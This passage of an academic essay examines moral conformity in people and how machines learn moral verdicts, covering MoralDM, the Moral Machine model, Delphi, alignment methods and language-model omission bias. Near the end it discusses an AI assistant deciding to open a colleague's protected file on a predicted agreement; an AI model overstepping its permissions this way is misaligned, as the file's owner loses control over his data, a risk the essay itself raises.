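Someone who treats the group's view as evidence weighs it against her own confidence, so three moderately reliable peers barely affect a verdict she is nearly sure of. If she instead replaces her answer with the group's, she discards her confidence too. A theorist can adjust the 60% or the 30% to make the two models agree at almost any one starting point, but they will then disagree at others. Strongly held verdicts are therefore the best test of the two models.

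The calculation for added evidence depends on two assumptions that may be false. It assumes that the peers judged independently. If the second and third copied the first, their answers add no evidence, and Lena's chance rises only from 20% to 27%. It also assumes that her chance of giving an answer equals her confidence in it. If she always gave the answer that seemed more likely to her, she would still say "forbidden" at 46%, because that is less than half.

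### What happened to strongly held verdicts

Three of the dilemmas in the Zoom experiment come close to this test: the woman's dialysis, the exploited daughter and the healthy man's organs. Almost nobody who answered alone accepted these acts, but after the confederates accepted them, 15% to 23% of participants did too.

On all eight dilemmas, roughly one in six of the people who would have disagreed with the group gave its answer instead, as one would expect if people replaced their own answer at that rate. The results fit less well with the idea that the group's view adds the same amount of evidence to people's own judgment on every dilemma. On the five dilemmas that divided people, the group multiplied the odds of its own answer by between 1.4 and 2.2. The largest of these factors would have raised acceptance in the dialysis case from 5% to only about 10%, but the actual figure was 23%.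 If 2% of people would really accept exploiting the daughter without the group's influence, the same factor would raise this to about 4%, but the actual figure was 17%.

This comparison favours replacement, but not decisively. Paruzel-Czachura and her colleagues did not design the experiment to compare the two models, and with 120 participants the percentages are imprecise. People may also treat the group as stronger evidence in some cases than in others. They would probably trust four strangers less after hearing them approve of something outrageous, which would make it even harder to explain the high figures as people adding the group's view to their own. But some participants may have suspected they had misunderstood the story, and so changed their description of the act.

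The group's view may also have replaced only what people said. Nobody asked the participants again in private, and they may have agreed to the daughter's exploitation just to avoid disagreeing with strangers. Given what they agreed to, this seems the most likely explanation for most of them.

Ratings on a scale would be more informative than yes-or-no answers. If people add the group's view to their own, most ratings should move a little towards the group's. If people replace their view, most ratings should stay where they were and a few should move all the way to the group's. The average change could be the same in both cases, so researchers would need to look at how individual ratings moved.

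### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt's 2001 social intuitionist model treats the influence of other people as a normal part of moral judgment. In this model, a verdict usually comes from an intuition, a quick sense that the act is good or bad, and reasoning follows. Hauser and colleagues call such a mind "Humean", after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions.

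Other people affect the intuition in two ways. Suppose Maya tells Tom that a man was wrong to read his friend's diary. If she describes how humiliated the friend must feel, her reasons may give Tom an intuition he did not have. But her verdict alone may also give him that intuition, because he likes Maya and tends to feel as she does. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict, or look at a case from another side and feel differently about it, but he thinks this seldom happens when they are alone.

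In both Mikhail's moral grammar and Haidt's model, verdicts generally come before the reasons people give for them, but the models differ in what produces the verdict. In Mikhail's model, Maya can change the result of Tom's computation only by giving him a new fact about the act, such as that the man meant to embarrass his friend. Her disapproval alone can change his verdict in Haidt's model.

The two views may be compatible, depending on how much the moral grammar is supposed to do. Hauser and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of their view. In the weak version, the mind analyses the causes and consequences of an act, and this leads to emotion or reasoning, which produces the verdict. Tom could feel disapproval because his mind has worked out that Frank uses the man on the bridge, and his friends' approval could weaken that feeling. In the strong version, the analysis itself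 produces the verdict, and emotion follows. Maya could then change how Tom feels about Frank, but his feelings would come too late to affect his initial verdict.

Haidt's model leaves open whether a group's view adds to a person's own judgment or replaces it, because a friend's disapproval might either weaken an intuition or replace it. But the model predicts that many people who conform will have sincerely changed their minds, and will justify their new verdict without mentioning the group.

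### Does conformity leave competence intact?

A defender of moral grammar can accept all the findings on conformity and argue that they concern only performance. A speaker can know grammar and still make mistakes in front of a crowd. Similarly, Lena might know that Frank is not permitted to push the man, but say otherwise because four people are looking at her.

This defence can be tested by having people answer again in private. If the group affected only what they said, they should return to their original verdicts. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, point out that most measures of conformity don't separate compliance from acceptance. They developed a task that measures both in the same person, and found that compliance increased with the size of the majority.

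A delay makes the test harder to pass. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* reports an experiment in which 37 children rated the attractiveness of faces, learned their peers' ratings, and rated the faces again a day later. The second time, the children gave higher ratings to faces that their peers had rated above the child's own first rating than to faces on which their peers had agreed with the child. Lower peer ratings had no comparable effect. The result is only just statistically significant and concerns faces, but experimenters could use the same method with moral verdicts.

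Evidence on whether conformity changes people's private answers to moral dilemmas is mixed. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes two studies that appear to disagree. Cornwell and colleagues (2019) found that people who conformed to a publicly announced majority generally changed their private attitudes as well. Rom and Conway (2018) found that people moved towards whatever an imagined observer favoured, but only in public. The two results may both be right, because a majority's view is some evidence about the answer, while people mainly follow a single observer's view to please that observer.

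A lasting change in people's private judgments would refute the claim that the group affected only what they said. But their competence could still be intact. Someone who trusts a calculator more than her own sum still knows how to add. Similarly, Lena can accept the group's verdict on Frank and keep the rule that made her condemn him. She might also repeat her public answer in private just to be consistent.

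How people judge new cases is therefore the more important test. An experimenter could measure how much worse participants judge harm used as a means than harm caused as a side effect, then have a group approve of several acts that use someone as a means. A month later, the participants would privately judge new stories of both kinds. If they distinguished less between means and side effects than before, but still described the new acts correctly, the group would have changed the participants' rule or how much weight they gave it.

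Defenders could reply that adults keep learning moral rules from other people. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that conformity leaves competence intact. It also fits poorly with the linguistic analogy. Hauser and colleagues suggest that each culture adjusts a shared moral grammar, and wonder whether people learn their first moral norms easily but struggle with those of a new culture, as they do with a second language. If so, an hour with four strangers should hardly affect an adult's moral rules.

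Like any appeal to performance, this defence can't be tested unless its supporters say in advance which answers reflect competence. Otherwise, no result could count against the theory. If people keep their new verdict in private, supporters can say they are still thinking of the group. If people also judge the surgeon more leniently, supporters can say the surgeon reminded them of Frank. Supporters could treat the answers people give privately a month later as reflecting competence, but they would then have to accept those answers even if the group had changed them.

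### When groups talk it over

Asch's confederates gave answers without reasons. In a discussion, people also hear arguments, and they may have to agree on one answer. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) compared the verdicts of groups with those the same people gave alone. Keshmirian's thesis describes two such experiments in detail.

In the first, 73 people in Munich, in 16 groups of four or five, read 16 stories in which somebody breaks a moral norm to benefit a larger number of people. Some were standard sacrificial dilemmas. Others were closer to everyday life, such as one about keeping quiet when a friend's partner is unfaithful, so as not to spoil a happy relationship. Participants privately rated each decision from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). The groups then had three minutes to discuss each of eight stories and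 agree on a rating. Afterwards, participants rated all 16 again in private.

The groups' ratings were significantly higher, and so more consequentialist, than their members' private ratings either before or after the discussion. The private ratings did not change, even for the stories that people had discussed. This counts against the idea that the discussion supplied convincing arguments, since people who had been convinced should have kept their new views. Keshmirian concludes that being in a group temporarily reduces stress, which makes it easier to accept harm for a better outcome. This explanation was not among the researchers' preregistered hypotheses.

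They tested this more directly in the second experiment, in which 70 people in 15 groups discussed eight stories on Zoom. Participants also completed an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in the groups and 4.01 in private afterwards. Only the rise from the first private ratings to the group ratings was statistically significant. More than half of that rise remained in the final private ratings, although what remained could be due to chance. The figures therefore do not establish Keshmirian's claim that the effect was short-lived in this experiment too.

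The anxiety scores are a bigger problem for her explanation. Anxiety was lower after the group stage than after the first private stage, but it was lowest after the final private stage. If lower stress makes people more consequentialist, the final ratings should have been the most consequentialist. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the discussion carried over, but then its effect on people's verdicts should have carried over too.

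A group's rating can also differ from its members' average without anyone changing their mind. If members who accept a sacrifice argue more confidently than those who reject it, those who reject it may give way to reach agreement and later return to their own view. The agreed ratings tracked the members' first private ratings, as expected if the groups were combining existing opinions, but some members may have had more say than others.

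*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about language models, reviews several other explanations, including better reasoning in groups and a feeling of social connection. In the second Munich experiment, how connected people felt to their group did not predict the group's verdicts, but 15 groups are too few to rule out social connection as an explanation.

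*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* examines three reasons why groups might accept a sacrifice. They might care more about outcomes than individuals do, care less about moral norms, or be less reluctant to act. Most dilemmas cannot separate these reasons, because the sacrifice has the better outcome, breaks a norm and requires somebody to act. Researchers can separate them by adding cases in which the harm does little good, like ending the woman's dialysis, or in which a norm calls for action, like stopping a colleague from taking a patient's organs. A statistical model then estimates the influence of each factor. Groups were more sensitive to outcomes than individuals, but no different in their sensitivity to norms or their reluctance to act.

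This suggests that discussion leaves people's rules largely intact and leads them to give more weight to the number of people who benefit. That result is fairly favorable to moral grammar. But the model describes patterns in answers, so it cannot show whether members would give outcomes the same weight once alone.

Discussion does not always make people more consequentialist. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 Japanese undergraduate women whether one should pull a lever that would kill one person and save five. When they had five seconds to answer, 52.9% said yes. When they answered again without a time limit, 43.7% did. After they discussed the dilemma for about five minutes in groups of three or four, 37.0% did.

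Agreement had already fallen by nine percentage points before the discussion, and it fell by another seven afterwards. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, and the study included no comparable dilemma without a discussion, so the second fall may have come from further thought or from answering the same question again. The students also became more reluctant to take responsibility for the one person's death, and those who were more reluctant were less willing to pull the lever.

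Responsibility might explain why the German and Japanese results differ. The German groups gave a joint answer, so nobody had to take responsibility for it alone. The Japanese students discussed the dilemma together, but each then answered for herself and may have been more aware of what the others would think. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in country, the dilemmas used and the wording of the question. An experimenter could test it by asking some groups to agree on an answer after the discussion and asking the members of other groups to answer separately.

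### What people think others would accept

People may also consider others' views by guessing them. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants about switch and footbridge cases. For each case, participants first estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, then gave the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, that they would make the sacrifice themselves.

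In both samples, people's own likelihood of acting was lower on average than their estimate of how many others would find the act acceptable. Jiang and Harvey had expected the opposite, because in earlier studies people had been more willing to make a sacrifice than to call it acceptable. In one, people chose to act 51% of the time but judged acting acceptable only 43% of the time. But the earlier studies had asked what participants themselves found acceptable, not what they thought others would. Jiang and Harvey suggest that people like to think of themselves as more principled than others, and therefore expect others to approve of sacrifices they would not make themselves.

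The gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who made similar estimates to the English participants of what others would accept but were less willing to act. Jiang and Harvey think the Chinese participants may have cared more about the people who would disapprove. Someone who believes that half of her compatriots would approve also believes that half would not, and may refuse to act for fear of their blame. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The difference between the samples was small and only just significant, and the English participants were on average 13 years older.

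People's choices therefore do not simply copy what they think others accept. But this is weak evidence that they add others' views to their own, because the study asked what people would do, not whether it was permissible. Someone could think it permissible for Frank to push the man and still be unable to do it herself. Jiang and Harvey also did not change what participants believed about other people, so they could not measure the effect of those beliefs.

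A follow-up study could ask people for a verdict and an estimate of how many others share it, then show half of them the true figure. If people add others' views to their own, those who learn that more people disagree with them than they thought should become less sure, but those who were almost certain should rarely switch sides. If some people replace their verdict with the majority's, some of those who were almost certain should switch too.

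## Three ways to build a machine that judges

Engineers who want a machine to reach moral verdicts have to decide what it should compute. If people judge by a moral grammar, engineers can try to write the same rules into a program. If children pick up moral rules from the verdicts of the people around them, as Nichols thinks, a machine could learn from many such verdicts. And if people judge by what everyone affected would accept, engineers could try to program a machine to work out what that is. Researchers have tried all three designs, and each has difficulties that come from the theory behind it.

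### Writing the rules in

Mikhail's model is close to a program. A programmer could store an act as a list of events, recording when each one happens, what causes it, whether it is good or bad, and whether it is a battery or a homicide. The program would trace the chain of causes from the agent's goal back to the agent's first movement and treat everything on that chain as a means. It would then check the conditions of double effect. Given the right lists for Denise and Frank, it would return Mikhail's verdicts.

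The hard part is filling in the list. Suppose a man writes that he told his sister's fiancé about her debts because he was worried, and that the fiancé then left her. If he wanted the fiancé to leave, the break-up was his goal. If he only wanted the couple to start out honestly, it was a side effect. His account fits both readings, so somebody has to choose between them before the program can apply any rule, and that choice may determine the verdict.

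*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program that tackles part of this problem. It turns a story in simplified English into logical statements, with some human help, and draws on a store of 1.2 million everyday facts. Unlike Mikhail's rules, its rules concern "sacred values", such as human life, which people refuse to trade against other goods.

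In one of its test cases, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most people asked said they would not divert the convoy. Mikhail's rules would permit diverting it, since the 100 deaths are a side effect, but the question was what people would do, not what is permissible.

MoralDM gives diverting the convoy a value of 900 (1,000 saved minus 100 dead) and doing nothing a value of −900. It then checks whether the two values are close, meaning that the gap between them is at most *k* times the larger one, ignoring minus signs, where *k* is a number from 0 to 1. A sacred value raises *k*, in this case from 0 to 1, which makes the program less sensitive to numbers. If the values are close, the program picks the option that violates no sacred value, so it leaves the convoy alone. The published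 formula does not give this result, because the gap is 1,800 and even the highest *k* allows only 900. The program presumably computed something slightly different.

MoralDM can also compare a new case with ones it has already solved, like the imaginary judge who goes by resemblance. In a first test, it matched most people's choice in all eight scenarios. But in all eight, people had chosen the option with the worse total outcome, so a program that always did so would have scored just as well. In a second test, with 12 scenarios, the rules alone got 8 right and the comparisons alone got 11. The rules failed on a case about Israeli settlements because the program lacked the information that some Israelis hold land sacred. The comparisons got that case right by matching it to others, such as one about a nature reserve.

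In the second test, the researchers had to encode 8 of the 12 scenarios by hand because the language component could not translate them. Even the stories it could translate contained part of the analysis. The convoy story states that the order "will cause 100 people to die", so the program did not have to work out the cause of those deaths. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* points out that MoralDM compares each new case with every case it knows, which would be unworkable with as many cases as a person remembers.

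Other programs keep the moral rules separate from the machine's ordinary task. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, describes a system that finds the best way to complete its task within an ethical framework that the designer specifies separately. One example uses prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. Keeping the framework separate should make it easier to inspect and change, but a designer still has to specify which situations breach a duty.

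Awad and colleagues also expect written rules to fail in unusual cases, such as when a customer at the deli only needs a new spoon. They propose storing people's judgments in a network of conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. They add entries for the scenario and its likely effects, so the program can work out when to set the rule aside. This handles exceptions better than a flat rule, but only if someone has thought of the considerations that might matter.

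### Learning weights from the Moral Machine

Designers who do not know the rules can try to infer them from people's choices. The Moral Machine website asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, predicted these choices from abstract features of the characters, such as being old, female or a doctor, along with whether they were passengers and whether they were crossing on a red light. Each respondent has a weight for each feature. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone it saves, and the model turns the difference between the two outcomes into a probability:

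probability of swerving = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Here U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course. Suppose a respondent gives each person 1 point, adds 0.5 for a child and takes off 0.4 for crossing on red. Swerving would save two adults who are crossing on red, for a value of 1.2. Staying on course would save one child in the car, for a value of 1.5. U is −0.3, so the respondent has a 43% chance of choosing to swerve. If the adults had been crossing on green, U would be 0.5 and the chance would be 62%.

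A visitor answers only 13 questions per session, too few to estimate so many weights, so the model assumes that each person's weights vary around the average for a group, such as a country. If a Dane's first few answers give no information about doctors, the model uses the average weight that other Danes give doctors. It also estimates which weights are correlated. For example, someone who values infants highly will probably value pregnant women highly too.

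To test the model, Kim and colleagues used 130,000 decisions by 10,000 people. They fitted it to each sampled person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 to 128 people, but those of a version that treated each person in isolation did not. The model's predictions were also least certain for the scenarios that people took longest to answer.

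This model works like the judge who adds up points, and it has the same limits. The formula doesn't represent how a death comes about, so it would predict the same answer for Denise and Frank if the people involved were the same. It also has no term for a general reluctance to intervene, which explained much of the difference between British and Chinese students' choices. And it can't show why the members of a group agree. Danes might have similar weights because they share a principle or because each is wary of disagreeing with the others, and the group average would be the same either way.

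### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, gave moral verdicts on everyday conduct described in ordinary English. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong, although no one had written a rule about bears.

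Most of the examples came from a project in which crowdworkers read short descriptions of situations, taken from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of stories. They wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, for instance that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues then created more examples from this material by turning statements into questions, adding background details and reversing rules so that the right answer became "no". The 1.7 million examples are therefore based on far fewer separate human judgments.

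The usual figure for Delphi's accuracy is 92.8%, the average of two tests in which a majority of three crowdworkers found its answers plausible 91.2% and 94.3% of the time. When Delphi had to classify acts as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, it matched the recorded label 80.4% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 40.6%.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) add a comparison with GPT-4, which scored 79.5% without any examples. They take this as evidence that machines need explicit moral teaching. But part of Delphi's lead must come from learning the test's format and its annotators' habits, because GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when shown just 30 examples, and Delphi itself reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of its data.

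Members of the public soon found bad answers that the test had missed. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it wasteful to spend $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children but okay to spend $15 million. Visitors also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts. For example, it could accept running a red light if the driver was in a hurry.

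Jiang and colleagues looked for bias more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 resulting statements, and about 6% of those concerning social class or income. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the apparent bias may therefore have been an accurate description of how the world treats poor people. Delphi, whose annotators were mostly white, educated Americans, also labeled it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

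### The critics and the reply

The main published criticism of Delphi is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). A first version, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, appeared in 2021, the month after Delphi's release.

Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi labeled drinking soy milk as bad if one is allergic to soy, though this is unwise rather than immoral. The descriptions are also very short. People sometimes resolve a dilemma differently in virtual reality than on paper, so a phrase such as "stealing money if you are bored" may leave out details that would have determined their judgment.

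Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is that more accuracy would not help. At best, a system like Delphi reproduces what a poll of its annotators would have found at the time, including any prejudice that most of them shared. One example they mention is hostility to Roma people, which is a majority view in parts of Europe. Nobody can argue with the system or hold it responsible, because its verdicts are not any particular person's. Talat and colleagues would rather have machines with specific safety features, as cars have seat belts, than machines that judge right and wrong.

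In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues concede much of this. They say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions and that publishing its judgments does not mean endorsing them. They defend the mixed data by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That claim is doubtful, because small children treat hitting as different in kind from wearing pyjamas to school. The defence also does not apply to the soy milk example, which breaks no convention.

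On prejudice, Jiang and colleagues appeal to Rawls, whom Mikhail also claims as a forerunner. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments. He later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", using judgments and principles to correct each other, a method known as reflective equilibrium. Delphi, in their view, works from the judgments, and they built a hybrid to show how one might also work from principles. The hybrid breaks a description into parts and paraphrases, collects Delphi's verdict on each, adds verdicts from ten written rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, while the hybrid classed it as wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on provocative questions from the public and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

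In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues more broadly that machines which infer morals from examples are never guaranteed to reach a decision. This objection rests on the same proof about computer programs as Demont's objection to Mikhail, and both fail because a program that produces a single short answer always stops.

### What replaced them

The Moral Machine model and Delphi are now mainly of historical interest. Developers today train general-purpose language models and shape their moral answers along with the rest. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model is still learning from verdicts, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* compares this to judging by precedent, with the model searching for the answer closest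 to those people have already approved.

Written rules have also come back, this time in plain language. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, then trains on the improved answers. A model then rates answers using the same principles, and these ratings replace many human ratings. In Deliberative Alignment, a model learns to reason through a written policy before it answers.

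These methods partly solve MoralDM's problem, since a language model can process an untidy story without anybody translating it first. But the rules are less exact. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't specify what counts as harm, so the model's classification of harm depends largely on what people have written and which answers they have preferred.

### Asking what people would agree to

The same 2025 paper proposes that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach. Sometimes this means getting real people to negotiate, for example in a citizens' assembly. A system can also simulate a negotiation, or follow a rule that stands in for an earlier agreement. Suppose a town bans noise after 10pm, but on New Year's Eve all the neighbours have accepted invitations to a party and are happy for it to go on late. A system that took account of this, and of the ban's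 purpose of protecting the neighbours, could let the music continue.

Because negotiation is costly even in simulation, the system has to choose a method as well as an answer. The paper suggests choosing the method with the highest expected value of

(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × …) − cost of using the method

Suppose an AI assistant is helping Ana finish a joint paper due tonight. The data are in a protected file belonging to her co-author Ben, who can't be reached. If the assistant follows the rule against opening other people's files, neither of them gains anything, so the product of their gains is 0. If it simulates a negotiation, it may conclude that Ben would want the file opened, with gains of 3 for Ana and 2 for Ben. The product is then 6, and subtracting 1 for the effort of simulating leaves 5. If the file would help only Ana, Ben's gain is 0, so the product is 0 and the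 simulation is wasted effort.

The formula has a technical flaw because its answer can depend on the choice of units. Suppose the gains are 1 and 0.8 and the cost is 1. The product of the gains is 0.8, so negotiating is not worth the cost. In units half as large, the gains are 2 and 1.6 and the cost is 2. The product is now 3.2, so negotiating is worthwhile. The distortion gets worse with more people. Taking the square root of the product for two people, the cube root for three, and so on would fix this. The paper presents the formula as only one way of making the idea precise.

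The paper also reports testing four language models on 240 cases like Ana's. Breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved in half of the cases and only the rule-breaker in the other half. Models told to follow rules wrote short answers and did badly on cases that called for an exception. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to pick a method first were usually right, and their answers were between the other two in length.

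But an answer counted as "right" when it matched the one the researchers had worked out by imagining the negotiation. The experiment shows that instructions can make a model reason this way and that the reasoning takes more text, but it cannot show that the answers are morally better than those the rules gave. The researchers note that they tested only instructions, not training, and that real situations are more varied.

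The design inherits the gaps in the psychological theory, which has trouble with animals, infants and future generations because they can't bargain. It also adds a new risk. The assistant has only predicted that Ben would agree, and it made that prediction while trying to finish a task for Ana. If the prediction is mistaken or biased toward finishing the task, the assistant would open a file that a plain rule would have kept shut. Such errors matter less when people are merely judging a story. Simulated agreement is safest where the affected person can easily undo the result, which is often hard with protected files.

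To predict what Ben would accept, the assistant also needs to know what people like him want. It learns this mostly from the record of what people have said, so even a machine that reasons by agreement depends on the quality of that record.

### When the verdicts already contain the pressure

The evidence on moral conformity suggests a problem with that record. The argument goes like this.

1. People shift their stated verdicts towards those of others.
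2. The people who supplied the training data knew what others thought.
3. So the data contain social pressure as well as people's own principles.
4. A system that learns to predict the data learns both and cannot separate them.
5. So independent, private verdicts would be better data.

The experiments support the first premise, though the effect is moderate. In the Zoom experiment, about one in six people who would otherwise have disagreed with the group went along with it.

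The second premise is true of only some data. Visitors to the Moral Machine each made their own choices on a website. The crowdworkers behind Delphi's data also answered without hearing confederates answer first, but many of them were stating social norms. In one part of the training, the researchers wanted to predict the group's view, so the correct label was whether "general society" agreed with a statement.

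For a later version, Delphi+, the researchers showed annotators 78,131 questions from the public with Delphi's answers, and asked them to correct any answer they thought was wrong. The crowdworkers who rated Delphi's answers as plausible had also seen them before giving any verdict of their own. Wolff found that advice on moral dilemmas sways people about equally whether it comes from a machine or a human, so some of these annotators probably accepted verdicts they would not have given themselves. Asking for their verdict before showing them Delphi's would have avoided this. The problem is probably worse in the web text that general language models learn from, because people in online discussions often read earlier comments before adding their own.

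The damage depends on which side the visible majority is on. The table assumes that one in six people who disagree with that majority give in.

| Share who privately call an act wrong | Recorded share if most visible answers say "wrong" | Recorded share if most visible answers say "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 46% |
| 60% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 92% | 75% |

If the visible majority reflects what most people privately think, conformity makes people look more united than they are, but the most common verdict stays the same. The verdict flips only if the visible majority differs from the private one and the private majority is below 60%. That could easily happen in an online discussion where the first few commenters hold unusual views. On most questions, though, conformity would have little effect on a system that reports only the majority's verdict, while a system that reports how divided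 people are would be wrong more often.

The fourth premise is too strong. A system could distinguish the effects of social pressure from those of principle if the data included what each person had seen before answering. Researchers could then compare people who saw different majorities, as the conformity experiments do. Most collections of verdicts lack this information, but it would be easy to add.

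Having people answer privately removes the pressure from others in the room but, if Nichols is right, not the influence of their own upbringing.

Independence helps in guessing weights because errors in different directions cancel out when the guesses are averaged. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average was very close to the truth. The errors would have cancelled less well if everyone had copied the first guess. Talat and colleagues use the same example to argue that averaging does not suit morality, because no scale can settle a moral question. Their point holds even if moral questions have right answers, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not a prejudice that most people share.

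Such a prejudice is more likely to give way to argument. The best reply to the fifth premise is that other people may point out a fact that someone has missed or an inconsistency in what she says, and a verdict that has survived such criticism could be better than her first reaction. Talat and colleagues regard debate and dissent as essential to ethics, and on that view a collection of strictly private verdicts leaves out the most important part.

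The reply is right about reasons, but it does not apply to mere numbers. A person who learns that 58 strangers condemn an act does not learn what is wrong with it. In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, a reasoned argument moved people further than a count did. It would therefore make sense to collect private verdicts, let people exchange reasons without seeing a tally, and then collect private verdicts again. A designer who kept both sets of verdicts and the reasons could check which changes followed an argument. Nobody has yet shown that the second verdicts would be better. The experiments on group discussion show only that verdicts sometimes shift towards accepting a sacrifice and sometimes away from it, not whether they improve.

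### Predicting verdicts and justifying them

A researcher who says that the second verdicts are better needs some standard other than what people say, and so does one who evaluates a machine's verdicts. Suppose a machine learned to predict perfectly the verdicts of the free citizens of a slave-owning society. It would judge slavery acceptable, and any improvement in its accuracy would only have made it give that verdict more reliably.

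Researchers in this field usually say that they aim to describe moral judgments. Awad and colleagues, for example, state that their study of queues concerns what people think is right, not what is right, and Jiang and colleagues say much the same of Delphi. Talat and colleagues reply that a machine that produces moral judgments cannot avoid prescribing, whatever its makers intend. This is too sweeping, because a machine could report that seven in ten American crowdworkers call an act wrong, which is a factual claim about their opinions. But Delphi's answer was "it's wrong", and readers will reasonably take that as a verdict.

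When Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias, they themselves went beyond description. They assumed that every group should have every human right and counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error, whatever the annotators might have thought. The assumption is a good one, but it came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not from the data.

A designer who writes rules into the machine faces the same choice. People judge Frank more harshly for pushing with his own muscles, yet many of them say on reflection that physical contact should not matter. Including personal force in the program would make it better at predicting their verdicts but less consistent with the views they are prepared to defend. Psychologists can show that these verdicts and views differ, but not which of them the designer should build in. Contractualism holds that a rule is justified if everyone affected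 would accept it. That claim needs a philosophical defence, because evidence that people often reason this way does not make it true.

In reflective equilibrium, people use their verdicts to help justify principles, but they can also give up a verdict that conflicts with a principle they have better reason to keep. A machine trained only to match verdicts has no basis for giving one up. Delphi's hybrid version could overrule what it had learned by using ten rules that the researchers had taken from a philosopher. Its accuracy at predicting crowdworkers' judgments is not evidence that the researchers chose the right rules.

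## How language models judge, and when they give way

The text used to train language models includes many discussions of runaway trains, so a model that judges Denise's act permissible and Frank's forbidden may only be repeating what people have written about such cases. Less familiar stories are more informative. Since 2025, several teams have used them to test, as psychologists do with people, whether a model's verdicts follow features of the act and whether those verdicts hold when others disagree.

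### Acting, refraining and saying no

Vanessa Cheung and two colleagues reported in 2025 that language models, even more than people, tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *OMIT the Action* that this study used only 13 pairs of stories and a small set of models. They published a larger test with 218 pairs in October 2026.

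One pair concerns a badly injured deer that a friend could kill to end its suffering. In one version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must say whether to have him go ahead. In the other, he is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop him. Ending the deer's suffering requires answering yes and then no, while keeping it alive requires no and then yes. Answering no both times leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other, so the answers have only not intervening in common. Lee and colleagues count this pattern as omission bias.

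| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome preferred both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model answering at random would answer no to both about a quarter of the time, and yes to both equally often. Seven of the eight models answered no to both more often than yes to both, most by a wide margin, so chance does not explain the lean toward no. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model leaned less. None of the eight is among the leading models of autumn 2026, and it would be rash to assume that the trend extends to them, since Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward yes.

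The percentages also exaggerate how common the bias is. To choose the stories, the researchers had a model play five kinds of moral philosopher and kept those on which the philosophers consistently wanted opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged about 30% on these stories, but 17% on a random sample from the pool of 657.

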